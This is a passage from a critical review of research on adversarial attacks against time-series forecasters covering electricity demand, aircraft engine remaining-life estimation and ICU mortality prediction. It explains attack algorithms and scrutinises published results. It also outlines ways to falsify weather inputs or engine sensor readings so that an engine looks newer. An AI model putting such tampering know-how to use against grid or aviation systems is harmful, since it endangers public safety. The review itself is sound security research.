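Individual forecasts moved much further. At one hour, the power forecast was 2.10 kW on the original data, 1.36 kW after FGSM and 0.37 kW after BIM. At another, it rose from 4.51 kW to 5.24 kW after FGSM and 6.94 kW after BIM. Mode and Hoque warn that errors like these could cause shortages or wasteful surpluses. However, both examples come from the CNN, the most vulnerable of the three models, and were selected from about a year of test data. They also show the change from the original forecast, which may itself have been wrong. A grid operator would hardly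 notice an error for one house, so an attacker would have to push the forecasts for thousands of homes in the same direction.

### Would anyone notice the changes?

Mode and Hoque describe BIM's altered series as close to the original and hard to detect, but they did not run a detector. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026), a study of electricity price forecasts, treats 0.1 as the highest attack rate at which an attack can stay hidden. If the scales are comparable, that is half of Mode and Hoque's limit. The price study's researchers also had to replace negative values for load, wind and solar output with zero, because the attack's calculations did not account for what the numbers represented.

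This kind of check is easy on the household data. Voltage times current gives the apparent power, which active and reactive power together determine. If the current readings run from 0 to 30 amps, a scaled change of 0.2 is 6 amps, which at 240 volts adds 1.4 kW of apparent power that the other columns don't account for. An attack that follows the gradient in each column separately will usually break this relation, and a few lines of code would detect the mismatch.

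As in the engine study, BIM's examples stay close to the original partly because its steps are small. If a reading's gradient has the opposite sign for 40 of the 200 steps of 0.001, the reading ends up 0.12 from where it started, not 0.2. BIM still did more damage than FGSM with these smaller changes, so the gradient was useful. When Mode and Hoque raised ε, BIM's damage kept growing while FGSM's grew little, as expected if a single large step overshoots.

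The most obvious missing experiment is a comparison with random noise of the same size. In a purely linear model with 98 inputs of equal weight, chosen changes would move the forecast about ten times as far as random ones, but the ratio for this LSTM is unknown. The transfer results give some reason to make the comparison. BIM examples computed on the CNN raised the LSTM's error by 18.7%, close to the 22.9% from a direct attack, while examples computed on the GRU raised it by only 11.7%. This is odd because the GRU's architecture is much more like the LSTM's. One possible explanation is that the CNN's gradients kept the same signs over more steps, so BIM moved the readings further, and part of the added error came simply from the size of the changes.

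### Attacking a forecast made of random samples

Many forecasting models produce a range of possible outcomes instead of a single number. DeepAR, a model in Amazon's SageMaker toolkit, is an LSTM that outputs the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve for the next hour. It draws a random value from that curve, feeds the value back in as if it were a measurement, and continues hour by hour to the end of the forecast. Repeating the process 200 times gives 200 possible days, and the forecast for each hour is the average of the 200 values for that hour.

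This makes an attack harder, because the attacker needs to know how the average changes when a past reading changes. The chain rule gives the reading's effect on the mean and standard deviation that the LSTM outputs, but it can't be applied directly through the random draw. *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways around this.

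The older method, the score-function estimator, never differentiates the draws themselves. It weights each sampled outcome y by how fast the logarithm of its probability q changes with the input:

$$\nabla_\delta\, \mathbb{E}[y] \approx \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} y^{(l)}\, \nabla_\delta \log q\big(y^{(l)} \mid x+\delta\big).$$

Here δ is the change to the input x, and L is the number of samples. The estimate is right on average but very noisy. The alternative, reparametrisation, writes each draw as

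$$y_i = \mu(h_i) + \sigma(h_i)\,\eta_i, \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1),$$

where h is the LSTM's hidden state. The attacker draws all the random numbers η beforehand and keeps them fixed while differentiating. Each sampled day then becomes an ordinary function of the past readings, and the gradient can pass through every draw and back through the LSTM.

The benefit of reparametrisation is clear even for a single draw from a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 1. The average draw rises by exactly 1 for each unit increase in the mean, and reparametrisation gives this gradient for every sample. The score-function estimator gives 10η + η², where η is standard normal noise. This also averages 1, but its standard deviation is about 10. Even with the 50 samples that Dang-Nhu and colleagues used for each gradient, the estimate would have the wrong sign about a quarter of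 the time.

They attacked a trained DeepAR model with three LSTM layers of 40 units, which read a week of hourly consumption (168 values) and forecast the next 24 hours. They tried to raise or lower the forecast for the 18th hour by half while keeping the overall size of the input change (the square root of the summed squares) within a limit. With a limit of 1.0, the reparametrised attack lowered the forecast by at least 20% in 70% of cases. Spread evenly over the week, a change of that size alters each reading by about 8%, assuming the limit applies to relative changes, as in their share-price work. Raising the forecast was harder. At a limit of 0.8, the median error was about 15% for upward attacks and 20% for downward ones. The researchers attribute the difference to the data set.

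The lowered forecasts typically followed the original for the first few hours and then dropped below it. Feedback probably contributes, since each low draw becomes an input to the next hour's forecast.

In the share-trading experiment, a limit of 0.016 was enough to turn a profitable strategy into a losing one, equivalent to changing one price by 1.6% or a hundred prices by 0.16%. But the researchers computed each target from the share's actual later return, which a real attacker would not know. The electricity attack is more realistic in this respect because its target depends only on the model's own forecast. It is also fast enough for hourly data, taking three hours for a batch of 256 series, or about 42 seconds each. However, the attacker still has to alter a week of readings that the operator may already have stored and used.

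### One measurement in many windows

A forecaster that runs every hour with a 14-hour window reads each measurement 14 times. Standard attacks treat every window as a separate input, so they may raise the noon reading by 0.2 in one window and lower it by 0.2 in the next. An attacker who tampers with the meter or the stored record cannot do this, because there is only one entry for noon. An intruder who controlled the software between the database and the model could alter each window separately, but could probably also change the forecast directly and would have little need for an adversarial example.

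*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, from February 2026, makes this restriction part of the attack. Let $v_t$ be the reading at time t and $p_t$ the one change made to it. The change at position l of the window that starts at time n must then satisfy

$$\delta_{n,l} = p_{n+l-1}, \qquad |p_t| \le \varepsilon\,|v_t|.$$

The limit is relative (ε = 0.1), so the attacker can change each reading by up to 10% of its value and cannot change a reading of zero.

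To choose $p_t$, the method adds up the gradients from every window that contains the reading:

$$g_t = \sum_{i\,:\,t \,\in\, \text{window } i} \frac{\partial J_i}{\partial v_t},$$

where $J_i$ is the forecasting error for window i.

1. Slice the current altered series into overlapping windows.
2. Compute the gradient of each window's error with respect to its readings.
3. For each time, sum the gradients from all the windows that include it.
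4. Combine the sum with those from earlier rounds, a technique known as momentum, which steadies the direction.
5. Move the reading by 1% of its value in the direction of the sign, staying within the 10% limit, and repeat for ten rounds.

The restriction weakens the attack when the same change to a reading raises the error of one window and lowers the error of another. Suppose that raising the noon reading by one unit adds 3 to the error of one window and subtracts 1 from the error of the next. Separate attacks would raise the reading in the first window and lower it in the second, adding 4ε in total. A single value shared by both windows can add at most 2ε.

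The researchers tested four forecasters, each of which reads 96 steps and predicts the next 96. Only SegRNN, which reads the series in segments, is recurrent. For comparison, they ran standard attacks. When these attacks produced several changes to the same reading, the researchers picked one at random. The table shows the effect on SegRNN's mean squared error (MSE), the square of RMSE.

| Data | MSE before attack | Rise under BIM, one change picked at random | Rise with summed gradients |
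|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers | 0.377 | 6.5% | 10.6% |
| Electricity consumption | 0.206 | 8.2% | 14.8% |
| Road traffic | 0.694 | 0.3% | 4.0% |

The largest rise in MSE, 14.8%, is equivalent to a rise of about 7% in RMSE. After the researchers reduced the standard attacks to one change per reading, some of them, including PGD, slightly improved SegRNN's traffic forecasts. Raising SegRNN's error did not require full knowledge of the model, since changes computed on FreTS, a non-recurrent model, still raised its MSE by 12.9% on the consumption data.

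The clearest evidence of how much the damage in earlier studies depended on contradictory changes comes from TimesNet, a convolutional model, on the traffic data. When each window could have its own changes, FGSM raised the model's MSE by 86% and the strongest attack raised it by 105%. With only one change allowed per reading, FGSM raised it by 3.8% and the summed gradients by 15.5%. (FGSM, BIM and BIM with momentum all gave exactly 85.88% in the unrestricted test. This would happen if no gradient changed sign over the ten rounds, but it could also indicate a mistake in the code.) No equivalent comparison exists for a recurrent model, so Mode and Hoque's figures shouldn't be reduced by the same factor, but they look like upper estimates of what a consistent attacker could achieve with their methods.

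Summing the gradients prevents contradictory values but requires future data. The last window to contain a reading starts at that reading and runs for 96 steps, and its error depends on the 96 steps after that. With hourly data, an attacker choosing how to change today's noon reading would need measurements from up to 191 hours later, or about eight days. The method therefore suits someone who falsifies a stored record before an analyst runs it through the model. A live attacker would have to replace the missing measurements with forecasts, which would make the attack less effective by an unknown amount.

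### Choosing when to attack a live stream

A live attacker must choose each change before seeing later values and cannot alter values the model has already read. In *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2019) formalized this condition by letting the change to the value at time t depend only on values up to t − d − 1, where d is the delay in computing and delivering the change. Waiting lets the attacker see more of the series but leaves less of it to change.

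Gong and colleagues computed many attacks offline, with full knowledge of each series, and then trained a recurrent network to predict the changes each attack makes from the part of the series already seen. This can work when past values help predict future ones, as they do for electricity demand, which has daily and weekly cycles. However, they tested the method on a CNN that recognises voice commands, not on a forecaster.

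An attacker who can make only a few changes must also choose when to make them. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (2021) treats this as a version of the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates one at a time and must accept or reject each on the spot. When the timing was well chosen, plain FGSM attacks sometimes transferred to other models better than the stronger PGD attacks did.

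Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues applied the idea to electricity in April 2026 with INTARG. They used minute-by-minute data from the household that Mode and Hoque had studied and from 25 homes around Austin, Texas. Their forecaster keeps a rolling store of recent data and predicts one step ahead. Alongside each forecast, it gives an interval meant to contain the true value with a chosen probability. INTARG attacks when the current interval is among the widest of the recent ones, for example in the top 10%. It uses FGSM, BIM or a momentum variant of BIM, with ε between 0.05 and 0.15.

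Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe these as moments when the model is confident. But a wide interval normally means the model is unsure because demand is changing quickly or is near a peak. INTARG therefore attacks when forecasts are likely to be poor anyway.

The abstract of the INTARG paper states that the attack can increase prediction error up to 2.42 times, but that figure compares INTARG with another method that does not select when to attack, so it does not mean that forecasts became 2.42 times worse than normal. The comparison method comes from *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2024), which also describes training LSTM electricity forecasters to resist attack. The INTARG researchers measured their method's error only at the moments it attacked, and they do not report the error at those moments without an attack.

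Selection alone could produce a ratio of this size. Suppose a forecaster's RMSE is 0.25 in the most volatile tenth of the data and 0.08 in the rest. Its overall RMSE is then 0.11, so the error in the volatile tenth is 2.3 times the overall error even without an attack. The household results fit this explanation. As ε tripled from 0.05 to 0.15, the FGSM error rose from 0.117 to 0.237 for the comparison attack but only from 0.253 to 0.297 for INTARG. If the attack had caused most of INTARG's error, tripling its strength should have raised that error more.

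INTARG has better evidence of stealth than Mode and Hoque do, because the researchers ran a detector. On the household data, with BIM at ε = 0.05, the detector's F1 was 0.43 against the comparison attack and 0.25 against INTARG. But the paper does not make clear whether an altered reading stays in the rolling store and appears in later windows, as it would in a real stream. The researchers tested only a CNN forecaster, so INTARG provides no direct evidence about LSTMs.

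### Tampering with the weather forecast

An attacker can avoid much of this difficulty by altering weather forecasts instead of meter readings. Utilities use these forecasts, often from outside services, as inputs to their demand models. Because the forecasts cover future hours, an attacker can insert a false temperature for tomorrow afternoon without changing stored records. Weather services also revise their forecasts, so the temperature for a given hour can change from one window to the next without looking suspicious.

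Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, attacked forecasts of Switzerland's total demand in this way, changing temperatures by at most 4°F (about 2°C). Their LSTM's average error was 1.51% of the actual load on clean data. It rose to 9.04% when they computed the changes on a substitute model trained on the same data, and to 11.87% when they estimated the gradient by querying the target itself. A simpler recurrent network did about equally badly, at 9.82% and 11.68%. For the query attack they nudged one temperature at a time up and down by a small amount s:

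$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k} \approx \frac{f(x + s\,e_k) - f(x - s\,e_k)}{2s},$$

where $e_k$ is 1 for the temperature in question and 0 for all other inputs.

The limit is in degrees, which makes these results easier to judge than Mode and Hoque's. A day-ahead forecast can easily miss by a few degrees, so a single altered value would not stand out, although an operator could check it against another weather service's forecast. Even an accurate model would show some of the added error, because demand depends on temperature. Shifting every temperature by the same 4°F would show how much of the error an ordinary bad weather forecast could cause.

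Chen and colleagues then used the false demand forecasts to schedule seven simulated generators over ten weeks. When the attacks lowered the forecasts, the simulated operator had to cut off some customers on 27% of days under the substitute-model attack and 31% under the query attack. Their table has no column for unaltered forecasts, so it is unclear how many of these cutoffs the attacks caused.

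*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) studies how false forecasts affect recovery from a blackout. The forecasters, an LSTM and a CNN-LSTM hybrid, take 72 hours of past load and weather as input. At each step the attack changes only the weather values with the largest gradients. Changing ten values per step raised the LSTM's MSE 2.4 times as much as PGD did under the same limit, and the hybrid's 3.4 times as much.

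In the restoration tests, PGD had a fixed budget of 72 values, which would match a single weather variable over 72 hours, while the sparse attack could choose among four variables. If PGD had the same budget in the forecasting tests, the sparse attack probably beat this dense attack because it had a choice of variables. The sparse attack also picks its ten values afresh at every step, so it can change more than ten over many steps.

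The researchers also describe a query-based version of the attack. With 72 hours of four weather variables, one estimate of the full gradient takes 576 queries, and the attack needs a new estimate at each step. At one forecast an hour, a single estimate would take 24 days, and by then the window would contain none of the original 72 hours.

In a simulated network of four small grids, changing four weather values made the blackout plan for one grid fail and left 81% of its load without power. The plan failed because the real load was 2,844 kW, only 0.8% more than the 2,822 kW the plan allowed for. Chao and colleagues assumed that the forecaster was accurate apart from the attack. The Swiss LSTM's ordinary error of 1.51% was almost twice as large as the error that broke this plan, so a plan with so little spare capacity could fail on an ordinary day without an attack.

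## Estimating the remaining life of aircraft engines

An engine's remaining useful life is the number of flights it can still make before it fails or needs repair. Airlines and engine makers estimate it from sensor readings so they can service an engine when it is worn instead of on a fixed schedule. A wrong estimate for even one engine can ground an aircraft needlessly or keep a worn engine in service.

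Research on attacks against these estimates relies heavily on one set of simulated data. NASA's C-MAPSS program simulates a turbofan, the kind of jet engine on most airliners, as it wears out. In this data set, as *Time-Series Retrieval for Grounding Multimodal Language Models in Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026) explains, the training engines run until they fail. The test engines' records stop earlier, and the model has to estimate how many cycles are left after the last one recorded. A cycle is roughly one flight. The FD001 subset has 100 training engines and 100 test engines, all under the same operating conditions. Seven of the 21 sensors never change, so researchers use the other 14, which include temperatures, pressures and shaft speeds. An exception to the reliance on simulation is *On Adversarial Vulnerability of PHM algorithms*, which reports successful attacks on two real-world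 applications. (PHM stands for prognostics and health management.)

Mode and Hoque trained an LSTM with four layers of 100 units and a GRU with three such layers. Both read the last 80 cycles, so each window holds 80 × 14 = 1,120 numbers. Their CNN reads 100 cycles.

They attacked only the 37 test engines with at least 150 cycles of data, because the models are more accurate on longer records. On these engines, the clean RMSE was 5.83 cycles for the LSTM, 5.77 for the GRU and 7.92 for the CNN. Before this selection, the LSTM's error was 8.80. An LSTM described in *Predictive Maintenance* (2026) had an RMSE of 13.28 on FD001. The 37 engines are probably easy cases, since an engine with a long record tends to be closer to failure, when wear is obvious and there is less remaining life to misjudge. A low clean error also makes the same increase in error larger in percentage terms. Each engine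 contributes one estimate, so each model's RMSE on this subset is computed from 37 estimates.

### Two versions of the same results

Mode and Hoque used FGSM and BIM with ε = 0.3, running BIM for 100 steps of 0.003. They report that FGSM increased the RMSE by 234% for the LSTM, 194% for the GRU and 231% for the CNN, and that BIM increased it by 451%, 446% and 394%. But Mode's master's thesis on the same experiments, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Enabled Industry 4.0 Prognostics* (2020), gives all six increases as exactly 100 percentage points lower.

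The paper probably gives the attacked error as a percentage of the clean error and mistakenly calls it an increase. An error that is 234% of the original has increased by 134%. Elsewhere, the thesis uses "increase" in its ordinary sense, describing an error of 6.77 as 16% above 5.83. The table converts both versions into cycles.

| Model | Clean RMSE | FGSM, thesis | BIM, thesis | FGSM, paper | BIM, paper |
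|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 5.83 | 13.6 | 26.3 | 19.5 | 32.1 |
| GRU | 5.77 | 11.2 | 25.7 | 17.0 | 31.5 |
| CNN | 7.92 | 18.3 | 31.2 | 26.2 | 39.1 |

Absolute errors are also a better way to compare the models. Under BIM, the plain feed-forward network in the thesis ended with an error of about 30 cycles, worse than the LSTM's 26. It looks the most robust in percentage terms because its error rose by only 175%, from 10.98.

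The errors are large in both versions, but so is the limit on the perturbation. Another group later used the same trained LSTM and GRU on data scaled from 0 to 1, so the limit of 0.3 is presumably 30% of each sensor's range. Because operating conditions never change in FD001, most of that range comes from wear and measurement noise. Shifting readings by 30% of the range could therefore make a worn engine look much newer, in which case even an accurate model would be wrong.

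Mode and Hoque call the attack stealthy because altered readings often stay within the sensors' normal range, but a range check is a very weak way to detect an attack. They also tested perturbation limits as high as 1.2. A limit of 1.2 allows changes larger than the sensor's entire range, and BIM raised the GRU's error to 53.67 at that setting.

*RobustPdM* (Kundu, Siddique and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up from the same laboratory, added PGD and reported errors up to 11 times the clean level. It also reported that PGD had up to a fourfold advantage over FGSM and BIM. The fourfold figure may come from the comparison with FGSM, since PGD is so similar to BIM that such a large advantage over BIM would be surprising.

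### Examples computed on another network

Mode and Hoque also fed the examples computed on each network to the other two. The table shows the resulting RMSE for BIM. The values for direct attacks, in italics, come from the thesis's percentages.

| Examples computed on | Error of CNN | Error of LSTM | Error of GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | *31.2* | 28.45 | 24.12 |
| LSTM | 31.13 | *26.3* | 18.65 |
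| GRU | 30.45 | 19.52 | *25.7* |

The printed table doesn't show which side is the source of the examples, so this layout follows a worked example in the text. If the sides were swapped, the LSTM's error on the CNN's examples would be 31.13 instead of 28.45. The thesis gives errors of 29.45 for the LSTM and 27.12 for the GRU on the CNN's examples, with no explanation for the change. In every case, the CNN's examples do more damage to the LSTM and the GRU than those two networks' examples do to each other.

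In the LSTM column, examples made for the CNN degrade the LSTM's predictions more than examples made for the LSTM itself. Athalye and colleagues list this as a warning sign of misleading gradients. Alternatively, the paper's percentages may be correct and the direct attack reached 32.1. The transfer results are the best reason to doubt the thesis's version.

The CNN's examples were also unusually effective against the household LSTM, perhaps because BIM had moved the readings further. Here the direction of the changes must matter too. FGSM moves every reading by the full 0.3 whichever network supplies the gradient (unless the gradient is exactly zero), yet the CNN's FGSM examples gave the LSTM an error of 17.76 and the GRU's gave it only 10.89. Perhaps the CNN's gradient keeps the same sign over neighbouring cycles, so that its changes look like steady sensor drift, which any of the models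 would treat as a change in wear. Mode and Hoque did not test this, and they do not explain how they fitted the CNN's 100-cycle examples into the other networks' 80-cycle windows.

### Early errors and late errors

Mode and Hoque plotted the estimate at every step for engine 17. The GRU's estimate stayed almost constant until cycle 104 under FGSM and cycle 129 under BIM, then began to fall. They warn that an engineer would think the engine was healthy and needed no maintenance.

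A flat estimate early in an engine's life does little harm by itself, so the danger depends on when the flat stretch ends. The laboratory's earlier study follows the same engine to cycle 242. If both plots count from the start of the engine's life, the GRU's estimate was falling for the last 113 cycles, when the airline would have to decide on maintenance.

RMSE doesn't show whether a model overestimates an engine's remaining life, which is dangerous, or underestimates it, which is expensive. Suppose a model's estimates are perfect without an attack, and an airline removes an engine when its estimated life drops to 20 flights. If an attack lowers every estimate by 26 flights, the airline removes the engine with 46 usable flights left. If an attack raises every estimate by 26 flights, the estimate is still 26 when the engine fails, so the airline doesn't remove it in time. The RMSE is 26 flights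 in both cases.

The scoring rule that NASA published with the data penalises late predictions more heavily. With d for the estimated life minus the true life, each engine's penalty is

$$s = \begin{cases} e^{-d/13} - 1 & \text{if } d < 0 \quad \text{(maintenance too early)}\\ e^{d/10} - 1 & \text{if } d \ge 0 \quad \text{(maintenance too late).}\end{cases}$$

An estimate 26 cycles too low is penalized 6.4 points, and one 26 cycles too high is penalized 12.5. The second penalty is about twice the first, which understates how much worse an engine failure in flight is than an unnecessary workshop visit.

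Mode and Hoque report no such score. Their attacks, FGSM and BIM, enlarge each estimate's existing error, so they can push an estimate up or down. For engine 4, the CNN's estimate fell from 132 cycles to 97 under FGSM and 78 under BIM, which would at worst bring maintenance forward. The paper does not report how many of the 37 estimates became too high. An attacker who wanted to delay maintenance would instead raise the estimate by following its gradient, which doesn't require knowing the engine's true remaining life.

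### One set of changes for every engine

Basak, Rathore and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based Prognostics*, aimed only at estimates that are too high. Their group, at TCS Research in Pune, India, obtained the trained LSTM and GRU from Mode and Hoque. Instead of computing new changes for each engine, they looked for a single table of changes, U, that works when added to any window:

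$$\|U\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \qquad P\big(f(X+U) > (1+\alpha)\,Y\big) \ge R.$$

Here X is a window, Y the engine's true remaining life and f(X + U) the estimate under attack. With α = 0.1 and R = 0.99, the estimate should be more than 10% too high for 99% of windows. The method builds U gradually:

1. Start with a table of zeros.
2. Add U to a window from the data and check whether the estimate is more than 10% above the true life.
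3. If it is not, find the smallest further change along the gradient that makes it so, and add that change to U.
4. Cut back any entry of U that exceeds ε.
5. Go through all the windows in this way, shuffle them and repeat, stopping once 99% of estimates are too high or after three passes.

The researchers chose ε = 0.01, one thirtieth of Mode and Hoque's limit.

| Model attacked | U computed on | Estimates more than 10% too high | Mean absolute percentage error |
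|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | no attack | 28.4% | 14.7% |
| LSTM | LSTM | 86.9% | 48.3% |
| LSTM | GRU | 85.1% | 46.7% |
| GRU | no attack | 20.9% | 13.6% |
| GRU | GRU | 81.5% | 43.9% |
| GRU | LSTM | 81.3% | 44.2% |

More than a quarter of the LSTM's estimates were over 10% too high before the attack, which raised that share by about 58 percentage points. The criterion is also easy to meet near the end of an engine's life, since 10% of ten cycles is a single cycle. But the attack more than tripled the average percentage error, and changes made to fool one network worked almost as well on the other.

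The attacks with ε = 0.01 are better evidence of a weakness in the networks than those with ε = 0.3. Readings from T24, one of the 14 sensors, which measures the temperature at the outlet of the low-pressure compressor, span about 3.3 degrees Rankine across FD001, so a limit of 0.01 allows a change of about 0.03 degrees. Wear changes the reading by much more than that, so an accurate model's estimate should barely change. Basak and colleagues did not test random changes of 0.01, but these would probably have little effect because the networks were trained on much noisier data.

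All the engines in FD001 wear out through the same fault under the same conditions, which is probably why one table of changes can work for so many of them. Changes that make one engine look newer are likely to do the same for the others. A real fleet, with different routes, climates and repair histories, would be harder to attack with a single table.

Basak and colleagues recommend the method for real-time attacks because the attacker computes U in advance and needs no continuous access to the data. However, U specifies a change for each position in the window, and a reading moves back one position with every flight. The newest reading would therefore need the 80th column of changes for the current estimate and the 79th for the estimate after the next flight. The same conflict weakened attacks on stored electricity data. An attacker could target one scheduled estimate by starting 80 flights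 earlier and applying the columns in order. A constant offset for each sensor would avoid the conflict, but Basak and colleagues did not test one.

### False data on three sensors

The Missouri group tried simple false data on the same task before computing any gradients. In *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning*, Mode, Calyam and Hoque (2019) altered only T24 and two other sensors, a turbine temperature and a compressor pressure. They changed each reading either by a random 0.01% to 0.05% or by a constant 0.02%. The changes began at cycle 130, roughly when wear sets in, and lasted either 20 cycles or until the end of the record. The table shows the RMSE for 37 engines.

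| Model | Clean | Random, to the end | Constant, to the end | Random, 20 cycles | Constant, 20 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 6.09 | 49.13 | 38.07 | 21.80 | 20.04 |
| GRU | 5.36 | 43.80 | 35.38 | 19.30 | 17.64 |
| CNN | 7.50 | 139.15 | 85.07 | 46.91 | 31.46 |

If these figures are right, random changes to three sensors did far more damage than BIM's changes to all 14. The later papers present computed attacks as an advance on random noise and do not mention this contradiction.

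The percentages look tiny partly because they are percentages of the whole reading. T24 is always close to 643 degrees, so 0.05% of it is 0.32 degrees, or about a tenth of its range. That is still well inside the limit of 0.3, as are the changes to the other two sensors. The BIM attacker could therefore have made any of these random changes, and the worst change within the limit must be at least as damaging as any of them. BIM only approximates the worst case, but it should not do so much less damage than random noise.

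The changes to the sensor readings may have been much larger than described. If the code used 0.01 to 0.05 as fractions instead of percentages, the changes were 1% to 5% of the reading. For T24, 5% is 32 degrees, about ten times the sensor's full range. Errors of 139 cycles would be unsurprising with inputs so unlike the training data, and a basic range check would catch such inputs. Until someone repeats the experiment, its figures are poor evidence that tiny random changes can cause large errors in an estimate.

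The 20 cycles of false data affected estimates for more than 45 cycles. Damage can last long after the tampering ends because a false reading stays in an 80-cycle window for 80 estimates. If the damage faded soon after those 45 cycles, while the false readings were still in the window, that would fit the tendency of recurrent networks to weight recent readings most.

The attack was also easy to notice. For engine 17, the LSTM's and GRU's estimates jumped to around 200 cycles, and Mode and colleagues concede that the CNN's even larger jump might lead someone to look for a fault. An engine's remaining life doesn't increase between repairs, so software can reject any estimate that rises substantially. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) build a monitor around this rule in *ConfGuard* and test it against Basak and colleagues' universal attack.

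### Why the engine errors grew so much more

BIM raised the household LSTM's error by only 22.9%, compared with 351% for the engine LSTM in the thesis's version. The household increase corresponds to shifting every forecast by about 0.27 times the clean RMSE. On the same assumptions, the engine attack shifted estimates by 3.7 times the clean RMSE, or about 21 cycles, which is about 13 times as far relative to the clean error.

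Part of the gap comes from the size of the input window, which holds 1,120 numbers for the engines and 98 for the household. By the square-root rule for weighted sums, this difference accounts for a factor of 3.4. That is probably too high, because the oldest of the 80 cycles may have little effect on an LSTM's prediction. The higher limit, 0.3 instead of 0.2, contributes a factor of 1.5. Together they account for a factor of about 5, which leaves a factor of at least 2.6 unexplained.

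Most of the remainder probably comes from the clean errors. Household demand jumps when someone turns on an oven, and no model can foresee that from 14 hours of meter readings. The household forecast is therefore often wrong before any attack, and an attacker has to move it a long way to raise the average error noticeably. Engine wear is gradual and easier to predict, especially for the 37 engines with long records. If the same shift of 21 cycles were applied to the 2026 LSTM, which has a clean error of 13.28, the RMSE would rise by about 150% instead of 351%.

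An experiment on batteries in the thesis supports the same conclusion. Mode trained an LSTM to predict how many charging cycles lithium-ion cells had left and attacked it with ε = 0.6, twice the limit used for the engines. BIM raised the RMSE by only 83%, but the RMSE was already 145 cycles before the attack, so the increase was about 120 cycles. Percentage increases from different tasks are therefore a poor guide to which model is easier to attack.

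### A device on the aircraft's data bus

In Mode and Hoque's scenario, an attacker gains access to the aircraft and attaches a device to its controller area network (CAN) bus, the shared wiring that onboard units use to exchange data. The device records sensor readings and replaces them with altered ones. The scenario is based on a 2019 alert from ICS-CERT, the US government's industrial cybersecurity team. According to Mode and colleagues, ICS-CERT warned that such a device could insert false engine, compass, altitude, airspeed and angle-of-attack readings, and that pilots might be unable to tell them from real ones.

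The security company Rapid7 did the research behind the alert. It studied avionics for small aircraft, not airliners with large turbofans like the one in C-MAPSS. The research supports the claim that someone with physical access can insert false data, but it does not show that anyone has attacked a maintenance model in this way.

To compute an adversarial example, an attacker with access to the bus would also need a copy of the maintenance model or a good substitute. In the system that Mode and colleagues describe, that model runs on the ground, and the aircraft stores its readings and sends them down in batches of 20 cycles. A device that altered each batch just before transmission would have an easier task than one that changed readings one at a time, because it could see 20 cycles at once. But the model's window covers 80 cycles. To control all of it, the device would have to stay in place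 for 80 cycles without a mechanic finding it, and it would have to commit to its first changes long before the last readings existed.

Mode and colleagues argue that someone with this access might prefer falsifying sensor readings to attacking the flight systems directly, because existing defences would be more likely to detect a direct attack, whereas the false readings stay within the accepted range. But the attacker may not need to compute gradients to tamper with maintenance data. Anyone can learn from NASA's public data which way each simulated sensor drifts as an engine wears. An attacker who knows the equivalent drifts for a real engine could make it look newer by slowly offsetting a few sensors in the opposite direction, without needing a copy of the model.

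## Predicting death in intensive care

Hospital records have more gaps than engine data, because a laboratory may test a patient's sodium only once or twice a day. Sun and colleagues attacked an LSTM that predicts deaths from such records. Unusually, they wanted the attack to show doctors which measurements a prediction depends on most, so that staff could take extra care with those measurements.

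The study used 37,559 records from MIMIC-III, a database of critical care patients treated in Boston between 2001 and 2012. Its network has an LSTM layer of 128 units, a layer of 32 ordinary units, and a final layer that outputs one score for survival and one for death. The network's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.909, meaning it gave a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor about 91% of the time.

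Only 11.1% of the patients died, so Sun and colleagues dropped survivors from the training data until the two groups were equal in size. If the network's outputs were accurate probabilities for the balanced data, an output of 50% would correspond to a real risk of about 11%. The network would then predict death for anyone at above-average risk, which fits its high rate of false alarms. Flipping a prediction from survival to death could require only a small increase in estimated risk, from just below average to just above it.

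### Finding a few entries to change

Sun and colleagues give the example of a dense attack that would make a patient's record describe a different illness by adding both hypertension and heart failure when the patient has neither. A sparse attack also suits their purpose because a nurse could check a list of 27 entries, but not one of 912.

The attack looks for an altered record X′ that minimises

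$$\max\big\{Z_{\text{now}}(X') - Z_{\text{other}}(X'),\, -\kappa\big\} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |X'_{ij} - X_{ij}|.$$

Z stands for the network's two scores before it converts them into probabilities. The first term is the current prediction's score minus the other score. The constant κ, usually 0, sets how far the attack should push past the point where the two scores are equal. The second term, the L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

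The L1 penalty grows by λ for each unit of change, so the attack changes an entry only if each unit lowers the margin by more than λ. Entries with less influence stay unchanged. A penalty on squared changes would add almost nothing for the first small change to any entry, so the attack would alter nearly all of them slightly.

The absolute value has a corner at zero, where it has no gradient, so the algorithm handles the penalty in a separate step called soft thresholding:

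1. Start from the original record.
2. Move every entry a small step α in the direction that reduces the margin.
3. Work out how far each entry now is from its original value.
4. Shrink each of these differences by αλ, and set any smaller difference to zero.
5. Stop if the prediction has flipped. Otherwise return to step 2.

Suppose αλ is 0.02 and three readings have moved by +0.05, −0.03 and +0.01. After step 4 the changes are +0.03, −0.01 and 0. In symbols, with g for the margin term, the update is

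$$X'_{k+1} = X + S_{\alpha\lambda}\big(X'_k - \alpha\nabla g(X'_k) - X\big), \qquad S_\tau(a) = \mathrm{sign}(a)\max(|a|-\tau,\,0).$$

The paper prints something else:

$$X'_{k+1} = S_\lambda\big(X'_k - \alpha\nabla J(X'_k)\big), \qquad S_\lambda(a) = \max(a-\lambda,\,0).$$

The printed procedure shrinks the record itself instead of the change. With λ = 0.01, a sodium reading of 0.50 that had no influence on the prediction would fall by 0.01 each round and reach zero after 50 rounds, along with most of the table. This procedure could hardly leave 97% of a record untouched, and the accompanying text describes the correct one, so the mistake is probably in the paper and not in the code, as with Mode and Hoque's listing of BIM.

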